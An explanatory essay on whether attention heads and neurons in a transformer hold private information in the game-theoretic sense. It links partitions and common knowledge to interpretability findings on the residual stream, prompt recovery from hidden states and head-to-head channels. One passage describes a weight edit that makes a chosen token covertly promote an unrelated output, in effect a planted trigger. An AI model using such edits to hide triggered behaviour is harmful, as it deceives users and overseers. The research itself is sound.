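# Whether the Parts of a Neural Network Have Private Information in the Game-Theoretic Sense

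## What private information means and how a transformer's parts exchange data

In game theory, a player has private information when they can tell apart situations that look the same to another player. For example, a used-car seller who knows the engine is cracked can tell the damaged car from a sound one, while the buyer can't. Economists use the idea to study auctions, insurance and price-fixing, but its formal definition is very general and does not refer to markets or people.

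A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Training adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, until the network performs some task well. Researchers who study the parts of trained networks tend to describe them in social terms, saying that one part sends a message and another reads it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, likens the medium that the parts share to a public "highway" and asks whether some parts mainly use more "private" channels. "Private" is a metaphor there. A related literal question is whether one component (an attention head, say, or a single neuron) can distinguish states of the world that another component of the same network cannot, and whether that would put the two in the position of players with private information.

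Several answers seem defensible at first. Most components read from and write to one shared vector, so every part may have access to everything in it. But each part may take in only a slice of that vector. It is also possible that the parts are not players, and that game-theoretic terms either don't apply to them or apply only as a useful model. Few authors have posed the question in these terms, so much of the argument relies on inference from work done for other purposes.

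### States, signals and partitions

The formal account starts with a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. An observer receives a signal, which is anything whose value depends on the state. If two states produce the same signal, the observer cannot tell them apart. The signal therefore sorts the states into groups called cells, which together form the observer's information partition. States $\omega$ and $\omega'$ lie in the same cell for observer $i$ when $s_i(\omega) = s_i(\omega')$, where $s_i(\omega)$ is the signal $i$ receives in state $\omega$.

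Suppose a dealer draws a card that is red or black and high or low. There are four states: red-high (1), red-low (2), black-high (3) and black-low (4). Ann learns only the colour, so her partition is {1,2}, {3,4}. Ben learns only whether the card is high or low, so his is {1,3}, {2,4}.

An observer knows that something is true when it holds in every state of the cell she is in. Rasmusen (2009), in *Notes on Common Knowledge*, treats knowing as an operation on sets of states, and the card example is a simplified version of his. Let $E = \{1,2,3\}$ be the event that the card is not a low black one. Ann knows $E$ in states 1 and 2, when she sees red. Ben knows it in states 1 and 3, when he learns that the card is high. In state 2, then, Ann knows $E$ and Ben does not, and in state 3 the reverse is true, so each has private information relative to the other.

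"Ben knows $E$" is itself a set of states, {1,3}. Ann never knows that Ben knows $E$, because neither of her cells fits inside that set. In state 1, both of them know that the card is not a low black one, but neither knows that the other knows.

Private information can also be one-sided. If Carla sees the whole face of the card, each state is its own cell in her partition. She can then distinguish every pair of states that Ann can, and some that Ann can't.

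### Common knowledge

In state 1, Ann and Ben lack common knowledge. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone know the event, is much weaker.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses Aumann's partitions to test for common knowledge without checking an infinite list. The test starts at the actual state and moves to any state that some observer cannot distinguish from it. It repeats this step from each new state, for any observer, until no new state turns up. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state that can be reached this way. With Ann and Ben, state 1 leads to state 2 (Ann confuses them) and then to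 state 4 (Ben confuses 2 and 4), so $E$ is not common knowledge. In fact, the only thing that is common knowledge between them is that the dealer has drawn some card. With Ann and Carla, the test starts at state 1 and stops at state 2, so it is common knowledge between them that the card is red.

Suppose that in state 1 the dealer announces that the card is not a low black one. Ann and Ben both knew this already, but the announcement publicly rules out state 4 for both of them, so the walk can no longer reach it and $E$ becomes common knowledge. The same encyclopedia entry describes a picnic where several diners have sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and rings a bell repeatedly. If $k$ diners are messy, they all reach for a napkin at the $k$-th ring, even though for any $k$ above one they could already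 see that the cook's announcement was true. A public channel therefore both delivers content and establishes who knows that it has arrived, which separate deliveries of the same content would not do.

Aumann used the definition to prove that if two people begin with the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then the updated probabilities must be equal. Suppose the four cards are equally likely and the card is red-low. Ann gives $E$ probability 1 and Ben gives it one half. They can differ because neither probability is common knowledge. After a full exchange of conclusions, people must agree on those conclusions, though private information may remain.

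### From partitions to games

So far nobody has done anything with the card. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, took the step from differing information to games and described the difficulty as a regress. When two rival firms do not know each other's costs, what one should charge depends on what it believes about the other's costs, what it thinks the other believes about its own costs, what it thinks the other thinks it believes, and so on.

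His way out was to imagine a lottery held before play begins. The lottery assigns each player $i$ a vector $c_i$ that sums up everything particular to that player: costs, resources and state of information. The value of that vector is the player's type. Each player learns their own type and not the others', while everybody knows the probabilities that governed the lottery. Player $i$'s payoff is then

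$$x_i = V_i(s_1, \dots, s_n;\; c_1, \dots, c_n),$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are what the players do. Ignorance about the rules of the game, which Harsanyi calls incomplete information, has become ignorance about an earlier chance move, which is only imperfect information, and game theorists already had tools for that. A full plan for a player is a function from types to actions: if my costs are high, charge this; if low, charge that.

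Types and partitions are two notations for the same thing. A state lists every player's type, and a player's partition groups the states by that player's own type. In the card example, Ann's type is "red" or "black".

A game with private information needs more than differing partitions, however, and the extra requirements matter a good deal when the candidate players are pieces of software. Suppose Ben owns the card and offers it to Ann for £5, when a high card is worth £10 to her and a low one nothing. Ben's knowledge of the rank now has consequences, and Ann can infer something from his willingness to sell. If Ben is replaced by a gauge that displays the rank on the side facing away from Ann, the partitions differ exactly as before, because the gauge still separates states that Ann cannot. But the gauge has no options to choose among and no stake in the result, so it and Ann are not playing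 a game. If Ben remains the seller but every card is worth £10 to Ann, both have choices and preferences, and Ben still knows the rank when Ann doesn't, but this knowledge has no bearing on what either should do.

Private information requires players with choices and preferences, information partitions that differ between players, and at least one player whose payoff depends on the hidden fact. This dependence may be indirect. *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives the example of an auction, where the value of winning can depend on how much rival bidders know. Only the requirement about partitions carries over easily to things without minds, since an input that varies with the state is enough to meet it.

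### Watching what others do

In a repeated game, the hidden fact is often an earlier action. The folk theorems, the central results on these games, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Players cooperate because others would punish them later for defecting, which requires the others to find out that they defected.

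*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) distinguishes three kinds of monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, every player learns what every other player did. Under imperfect public monitoring, all players receive the same noisy signal, as when the firms in a cartel see the market price and have to guess from it whether one of them overproduced. Under imperfect private monitoring, each player receives a separate signal, and these signals may disagree. For example, a firm that sees only its own sales can't tell whether a bad month means that a rival secretly cut prices or that demand was weak.

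Mailath and Morris (2005) formally distinguish public from private monitoring in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal $y$, drawn with probability $\rho(y \mid a)$, where $a$ is the list of actions taken. Under private monitoring, a list $(\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n)$ is drawn with probability $\pi(\omega \mid a)$, and player $i$ sees only $\omega_i$. Players still have some private information under public monitoring, because they also know their own past moves. According to *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), letting them act on that knowledge as well as the public signal enlarges the set of payoffs they can reach in equilibrium.

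Private monitoring makes cooperation harder because players can disagree about whether a punishment is due. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a two-period example. In the first period, two partners each work or shirk. Each gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the worker loses 1. In the second period, which represents the whole future, each picks Good or Bad. Each gets 3 if both pick Good, 1 if both pick Bad, and 0 if their choices differ. The partners plan to work, and then to play Good if both worked and Bad otherwise. Under perfect monitoring, neither gains by shirking, because following the plan yields 2 + 3 = 5 and shirking yields 3 + 1 = 4.

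Now each partner gets a separate signal with independent errors, which reads "fine" 99 times in 100 when both work. If one partner gets a bad reading, she attributes it to noise, because the plan has them both working. She believes her partner's signal was fine with probability 0.99, which makes Good worth 2.97 to her and Bad worth 0.01, so she ignores her reading and plays Good. But a partner who foresees this can shirk and collect 3 + 3 = 6. Wolitzky proves that with independent signals of this kind, however accurate but not perfect, both partners shirk in every strict equilibrium (one where each player's plan is the only best reply to the other's).

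The original plan can fail even when both signals are accurate, because one partner can get a bad reading when the other does not. If the two signals are nearly perfect and nearly always agree, a bad reading for one partner means that the other probably had one too, and the plan survives. But Mailath and Morris show that near-agreement mainly protects plans that depend on a limited number of recent signals. If one early signal can affect behaviour indefinitely, players can come to disagree about which phase of the plan they are in.

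Known remedies include randomising, which makes signals informative again, and letting players talk to one another. Miyagawa and colleagues prove a folk theorem for players who can pay to observe each other accurately. It holds whatever the price, because patient players need to look only occasionally. It also matters who observes whom. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' moves and can message only those neighbours, and proves that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the rest connected.

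### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the design behind current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token's position. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and up to tens of thousands in large models. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. They regard it as a communication channel because it performs no computation of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. A more recent paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes it as a shared memory. The "global workspace" in the title is an idea from neuroscience,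 a limited store whose contents many specialised processes can use at once.

Attention heads, one of the two main kinds of component, move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that set how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, where $j$ can only be the same position or an earlier one in these language models. The head then multiplies each source vector by a matrix $W_V$ that extracts certain features, averages the results according to those weights, multiplies by a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none takes another's output from that layer as input. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

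The other kind of component is the neuron in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that follows attention in each layer. An MLP neuron works at one position at a time. In Wang's description, the neuron computes a number $a = r^{\top}x$, which measures how far the stream vector $x$ points along the neuron's reading direction $r$. It then applies a fixed function $g$ to this number and adds $g(a)\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its writing direction. A component is a reader when it takes input from the stream and a writer when it adds output to it.

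Since every write is an addition, the vector that arrives at layer $\ell$ is an exact sum:

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{before}\ \ell} \Delta_c(i).$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token at position $i$, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is the position vector in models that use one, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ wrote at that position. A researcher with access to the network can split any stream vector exactly into these contributions, but a component receives only their sum. Different sets of contributions can have the same sum.

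A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in neurons and heads that seem to read something and write its negative. They set aside layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before a component reads it, because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. The sum in the stream is still exact, but each component reads a rescaled version of it.

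An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This can work partly because of superposition, which means storing more features in a vector than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference. With five directions spaced evenly round a circle, a component reading along one of them picks up about 31 per cent of a neighbouring feature's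 strength. The network can tolerate this if features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step that cuts off small values removes much of the noise.

Some transformers replace the single MLP block in a layer with several parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small function, the router, computes a score for each expert from the stream vector at a position and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer adds the outputs of the selected experts to the stream, usually weighted by their scores. The other experts receive no input from that position in that layer, whereas every neuron in an ordinary MLP block receives the stream vector at every position.

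### Matching the two vocabularies

Elhage et al. and Wang describe channels of communication. Treating these channels as part of a game is an inference from their descriptions.

| Game theory | Transformer |
|---|---|
| State of the world | The prompt |
| Player | A component |
| Signal, or type | What the component reads from the residual stream |
| Action | What the component writes to the residual stream |
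| Strategy | The fixed rule, set by the weights, from readings to writes |
| Payoff | Perhaps the score that training improves |

The prompt is a fairly safe choice of state. Once training has finished, it determines every number the network computes until the model samples its next token, which then joins the text. This choice raises a question about who the players are. At the third position of a text, no component can distinguish two prompts that differ only from the fourth token onwards. Such differences in information are everywhere and hardly interesting if a player is a head at one position, but they largely disappear if a player is a head operating across the whole text.

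The choice of signal matters more. Imagine a residual stream of just two numbers, the first +1 for a red card and −1 for a black one, the second +1 for high and −1 for low. A neuron with reading direction (1, 0) has Ann's partition, and one with direction (0, 1) has Ben's. A neuron with direction (1, 1) computes 2, 0, 0 and −2 in the four states, so it merges red-low with black-high. One with direction (2, 1) computes 3, 1, −1 and −3, so it separates all four. All four neurons receive the same vector. If the signal is that vector, they all share Carla's partition and none has private information relative to another. If the signal is the number each neuron computes from the vector, their partitions differ. A further question is whether a distinction in a number counts if the component can't use it. Work on usable information, meaning what an observer limited to certain functions can extract,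 addresses this question.

"Action" fits less well than it seems to, because a player could have chosen a different strategy and had reasons to prefer this one. A trained head has neither alternatives nor reasons in any obvious sense, although training did, in effect, rule out other settings of its weights. A component's output follows mechanically from its input, but this is not a problem in itself, because a Harsanyi strategy is also a function from types to actions, and a player who has settled on one behaves just as predictably. Payoff is the weakest entry in the table. Training adjusts all the weights to improve one overall score, so if components have payoffs at all, they seem to share a single one, as the members of a team problem do.

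The table has no row for monitoring because it could go in two places. In a repeated game, all players move in every period and then observe what happened. In a transformer, later layers read what earlier layers wrote, but at any one position earlier layers never read what later layers wrote. Text generation has something like periods, since every component runs again for each new token. Within a layer, all the components that read at a position receive the same vector, which resembles public monitoring. But each computes its own projection of that vector, which resembles private monitoring with signals that may be closely correlated or hardly correlated at all.

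## The case that everything inside the network is open to every part

The simplest argument for openness is based on how a transformer is wired. The heads in a layer share one input, and the neurons in its MLP block share another, which usually includes what the heads have just added. Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer can apply any linear transformation to what it reads, so the design doesn't reserve any part of the residual stream for particular components. They also multiply one layer's writing matrix by a later layer's reading matrix to get "virtual weights", which connect every pair of layers and measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

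If a component's signal is the vector it receives, components that receive the same vector have no private information relative to one another. This doesn't establish how well they can tell different prompts apart, because the shared vector could have lost most of the information in the prompt. It also doesn't establish whether components at different layers have the same information.

### Why different prompts produce different vectors

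There are good reasons to expect losses. Attention averages many vectors into one, layer normalisation discards the vector's mean, and some activation functions give the same output for different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector. Let $\mathbf{r}(s;\theta)$ be the last layer's vector at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. If $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ steps of training, then with probability one

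$$s \neq s' \implies \mathbf{r}(s;\theta_T) \neq \mathbf{r}(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective.

The theorem applies to models that process text from left to right and have a finite vocabulary. Their activation functions must be smooth, like the widely used GELU. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

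The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts therefore rules out the first possibility, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts end in different tokens, the construction switches off every layer and gives those tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, it makes one head attend from the last position almost entirely to the point of difference and copy what is there. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that give at least one pair identical vectors still form a set with no volume, and randomly drawn weights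 fall outside it with probability one.

Ordinary training has probability zero of producing a collision. Outside a negligible set, a gradient step can stretch and bend regions of the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after any finite number of steps. Someone could build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

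Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the last token's vector at each layer and to Adam, a common training method. The proof does not cover training that clips the weights or uses low-precision updates, or any layer where some pair of prompts produces the same vector whatever the weights are. This excludes the stream before the first attention layer, which contains only the current token and its position. The theorem therefore supports openness only after the first attention heads have written to the stream. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's next-token probabilities.

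### Looking for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 in the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each of the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together. For Gemma 3 1B this made about 343 billion pairs, and none collided.

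Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers text from vectors. The vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so SIPIT can recover the tokens one at a time. It tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose vector matches the given vector. It then holds that token fixed and repeats the search for the next. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$, this takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials, whereas checking whole prompts could take $|\mathcal{V}|^T$. In a test on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

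Recovery depends heavily on how the search is done. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for each token by adjusting a continuous vector and converting it to a real token only at the end. They recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token prompts in GPT-2 small exactly, and 97.5 per cent when they allowed more search steps and checked more candidate tokens. Most failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together, while names and technical terms were easier to recover. SIPIT ran about 27 times faster than their standard version and recovered all of the first 100 prompts in the same test set, so the errors came from the search and not from any ambiguity in the vectors.

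SIPIT needs the vectors from every position, but according to the theorem the last one alone determines the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that single vector to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a network to attempt it on GPT-2, but it reproduced no text exactly and got only 7.8 per cent of tokens right. A similar network given one vector per token recovered 94 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. The evidence that a single vector separates prompts is therefore the proof and the collision tests. That is enough for a partition, which depends only on whether two states give different signals.

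### What this means for partitions

None of these papers discusses information partitions, so what follows is an inference from their results. Let the state of the world be the prompt up to some position. If every prompt produces a different vector there, each prompt has its own cell. This is the finest possible partition, the one Carla has when she sees the whole card, and every reader of the vector shares it. Depth makes no difference to the partition from the first attention layer onwards, because early and late layers separate the same prompts even if they arrange the information differently. The walk that tests for common knowledge never leaves its starting state, so everything about the prompt so far is common knowledge among these readers.

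The theorem also resolves the problem that a later component receives only the sum of what earlier components wrote. After training, the prompt determines every contribution, and no two prompts give the same total, so the total also determines each contribution, provided nobody has interfered with the network. When researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its stream, the result almost surely matches no prompt, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), so a partition over prompts does not cover such states.

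Readers at later positions can have private information relative to readers at earlier ones, but not the reverse. For example, the vector at position 5 determines the first five tokens, and the first three of those determine everything computed at position 3. Each token is common knowledge among the readers at its own position and all later ones. This is an exception to the claim that everything is open to every part, though a mild one if the player is a head operating across the whole text.

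### Reading a single number

So far the signal has been the whole vector. If the signal is only the single number $r^{\top}x$ that a neuron computes, a defender of openness can still argue that one number is usually enough.

Suppose four prompts produce the vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A neuron with reading direction $(a, b, c)$ computes 0, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It gives two prompts the same value only if one of the three numbers is zero or two of them are equal. Each of these six conditions defines a plane in the space of possible directions, and a direction drawn at random has probability zero of lying on any of them. The direction (1, 2, 4), for example, gives 0, 1, 2 and 4. More prompts and more dimensions mean more planes to avoid, but a random direction still avoids them all for any finite number of prompts. Neurons that read in such directions all have the finest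 partition, even though each computes a different number.

Trained neurons do not read in random directions. Training might well favour (1, 0, 0), which picks out the second prompt and merges the other three. But reading directions are also weights, so the argument about gradient descent should extend to them, giving training zero probability of reaching an exact collision. Training can still come very close to one. A neuron with direction (1, 0.001, 0.002) computes 0, 1, 0.001 and 0.002. These values separate all four prompts, but for most practical purposes the neuron detects the second and merges the rest. Its output may be coarser still, because the activation function ReLU turns every negative reading into zero. ReLU is not smooth, so the proof does not cover it.

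Bell's measurements suggest that larger trained subspaces preserve more of the distance between prompts. Projecting vectors from $d$ dimensions onto a random subspace of $k$ dimensions shrinks the distances between them to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of their original size. In ten language models, Bell projected neighbouring prompts onto the 128 directions along which small changes most affected the model's predictions, and the distances shrank by about as much as they would under a random projection. At that rate, a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream would keep one sixty-fourth of the distance, though this is an extrapolation, and a neuron trained to detect one feature could keep much less.

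### The effect of rounding

The proofs treat weights and vectors as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. This rounding matters little for whole vectors in tests on ordinary text. Von Strauss ran up to 100,000 texts through Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions, either at the usual 16 bits per number or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights, rather than the vectors, to 4 bits and found no collisions.

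Such samples would miss some cases where two prompts produce the same vector. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes roughly 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share one. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the count gives no reason to think that two meaningful texts share a vector.

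By the same count, a single 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, which is fewer than the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. A neuron that stores its output at this precision can't distinguish even all the one-token prompts. So on real hardware, the claim that one projection keeps every prompt apart is false, although the claim about whole vectors holds up well for ordinary text.

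### Installing a new reader

Openness might instead mean that a component could read anything in the stream if its weights were set to do so. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested this by editing a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Oskin took a neuron that was almost never active, set its reading direction to match the typical input to its layer when a chosen token was present, and set its writing direction to favour an unrelated token as the next one. Where the chosen token occurred, the unrelated token rose from 578th to first in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Elsewhere its rank barely moved, from 778th to 782nd, and the model's overall prediction loss rose by 0.25 per cent. The stream already carried the information needed to detect the chosen token, and changing one neuron's weights was enough to use it.

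Another experiment used a random direction, which no existing component had been trained to read. Oskin added it to the stream at layer 8, at a tenth of the positions, and installed a neuron at layer 10 to read it and promote an unrelated token. The added signal alone promoted the token by a factor of 1.1, the new neuron alone had no effect, and the two together promoted it by a factor of 3.5.

Such a signal had plenty of room, because the model's middle layers mainly used about 175 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and largely the same ones at each depth. The main obstacle was knowing which direction to read. In a related test with an installed attention head as the writer, the circuit worked better the more positions Oskin used to estimate the reader's direction, and it was still improving at the largest sample.

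This is good evidence that the stream is open to any reader. It is weaker evidence about what the existing parts can distinguish, because a partition depends on the signal a player receives. Ann would learn the rank of the card if someone turned it towards her, but until then she knows only its colour. The neuron at layer 10 could read the signal because Oskin had measured the right direction and set the weights to match. Without that neuron, the signal had almost no effect on the chosen token. Existing components may have responded to it in other ways, but random directions passed through the network with less change than the other three kinds Oskin tested.

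## The case that each part sees only a narrow slice

Once training ends, a component's weights are fixed and respond to only a few of the directions in the residual stream. If a component's signal is what its weights read from the stream, two components that receive the same vector can still have different information. How much this matters depends partly on the geometry of those directions and partly on timing, since a component can't read what later components write.

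### How few directions a component reads

In GPT-2 small, each head reads the stream vector through three matrices, each of which reduces the vector's 768 numbers to 64. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value matrix, $W_V$, extracts the content it moves. Together, the three matrices can respond to at most 192 directions, so the vector can change in at least 576 others without affecting the head. A neuron reads only one direction, so changes in the other 767 don't affect it.

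Layer normalisation is a partial exception, because it rescales the vector by a factor that depends on nearly all of the vector's numbers. Wang shows that there is one such factor per position. All the heads in a layer therefore receive the same factor, which makes it a little like a public signal. But a component reads only the product of this factor and its own projection, and can't separate the two.

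Different prompts still produce slightly different values along almost any direction, as the injectivity results suggest. The case that each part sees only a narrow slice is therefore about differences large enough to change what a component does.

### Matching writers to readers

Elhage and colleagues introduced a measure of how closely a reader's directions match a writer's. They called it the composition score, and Wang calls it the coupling coefficient. If $W$ is the writer's output matrix and $R$ the reader's input matrix, the score is

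$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 when the reader picks up nothing that the writer adds. It is 1 only when each uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

Suppose a stream has three numbers, one neuron writes along (3, 4, 0), and another reads along (1, 0, 0). Then $RW$ is the dot product, 3, and the vectors have lengths 5 and 1, so $C = 3/5 = 0.6$. For any two neurons, $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between one's write direction and the other's read direction.

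The square of this score, 0.36, is barely above chance. The three squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and for a random direction they have equal averages, so the average squared score for a random pair is one third. In a stream of $d$ dimensions the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$, which Wang proves for heads as well as neurons. In GPT-2 small it is 1/768, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.036, so a cosine of 0.6 would be far above chance.

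The score measures how selectively a reader matches a writer, but indicates little about how much information passes between them in total. A reader that took in every direction equally would receive everything, yet its squared score with any writer would be exactly $1/d$, the chance level.

### Narrow channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such matches among heads in GPT-2 small whose roles were already known. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A mover head in a late layer copies a name from earlier in the text, and several inhibition heads in the layers before it reduce its attention to the name that occurs twice.

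The plain composition score didn't reliably distinguish these pairs from random ones. Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to write each head's matrix as a sum of 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. This made the matches much clearer. In one inhibition head, a single part's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the head's average. The inhibition heads affected the mover head's queries through one direction each, and a head that detects repeated words affected the inhibition heads through two. They found no comparably narrow channel into a head's keys.

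To check that the model used these channels, the researchers removed the best-matching part from one inhibition head at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. This difference usually fell by 7 to 14 per cent, but removing the part from one of the four heads had little effect. They also replaced a head's output with a chosen point on its one-dimensional channel. Moving the point one way made the mover head ignore the first name, and moving it the other way made the head ignore the second, whatever the names were.

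A component that read only this direction would therefore put "Mary and John" in the same cell as "Anna and Paul", as long as the repeated name came in the same place. The mover head also reads many other directions, so it may be able to distinguish inputs that look the same along this one.

Narrow channels can also reach the limit of how many items they can distinguish. In another test, the prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing object. Merullo and colleagues found that three inhibition directions could point the mover head to different items in the list, with a separate region of this three-dimensional space for each item. At around nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the point in this space by hand raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight, it raised accuracy to about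 51 per cent, roughly the unaided model's accuracy with four. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, a 2024 study of the same names task, also found that low-dimensional signals between heads causally affect attention in GPT-2.

### A map of seven models

These studies started from behaviour that researchers already understood. In August 2026, Wang instead used only the weights to score every pair of components in which the writer comes before the reader. The resulting map covers three sizes of GPT-2, the similar GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. It includes about 633 million pairs in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B.

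The table gives the percentage of head pairs that lie at least two standard deviations above or below chance. "Query", "key" and "value" refer to the matrix through which the later head reads the earlier one's output.

| Model | Query: above / below | Key: above / below | Value: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61 / 27 | 55 / 34 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 62 / 20 | 54 / 28 | 25 / 58 |
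| GPT-2 large | 70 / 15 | 63 / 23 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48 / 33 | 40 / 39 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 65 / 16 | 50 / 27 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 52 / 12 | 55 / 14 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50 / 10 | 84 / 4 | 31 / 50 |

In every model, more pairs are above chance than below in the query and key channels, and the reverse is true in the value channel. So the weights make it easier for earlier heads to influence where later heads attend than what those heads copy. Wang doesn't know why the value channel differs.

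Before training, only 2 or 3 per cent of pairs fall on each side of chance. In Pythia-160m, 61 per cent of pairs in the key channel were above chance after a thousand training steps and none were below. Low scores appeared over the next three thousand steps and became more common until training ended. Training therefore moves many readers away from what particular writers add. This is better evidence for separate slices than the size of the matrices alone, because random matrices of the same size would not produce this pattern.

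Wang then selected the head pairs in GPT-2 small whose scores stood out even among trained pairs of the same kind, which left 1,051 of 28,512 possible links. The first two layers mostly contain broadcasting heads, whose output many later heads read, while the middle and later layers mostly contain receiving heads. The median distance between linked heads is five layers. The links form five communities, each covering at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

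Some neurons have direct links too. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs have a cosine of at least 0.5 between the first neuron's writing direction and the second's reading direction, when essentially none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activity of the neurons in these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. These links come closest to the "private" channels in Wang's metaphor, but other neurons can still read the same direction. They are also rare, and most of the 623 million neuron pairs have about the cosine expected by chance.

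Other parts of the map suggest that components throughout the network share access to information about the current token, because heads and neurons in every layer read the token embeddings more strongly than chance. The heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position vectors strongly, but almost all other heads read them less than chance.

### Removing a community of heads

To test whether the map identifies working groups, Wang disabled one community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small. This community contains the model's five induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help copy what came after it. Each test prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so the model could predict the second half only by copying. Wang measured how much lower the prediction loss was in the second half than in the first.

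Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7 per cent of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets of heads, matched for size and layer, removed a median of 1.9 per cent. The five induction heads accounted for 60.8 per cent, and the other 25 for 72.9 per cent. Together these exceed the 94.7 per cent for all 30 heads, which suggests that the two groups partly duplicate each other. Duplication counts against private information because several heads can then act on the same distinction.

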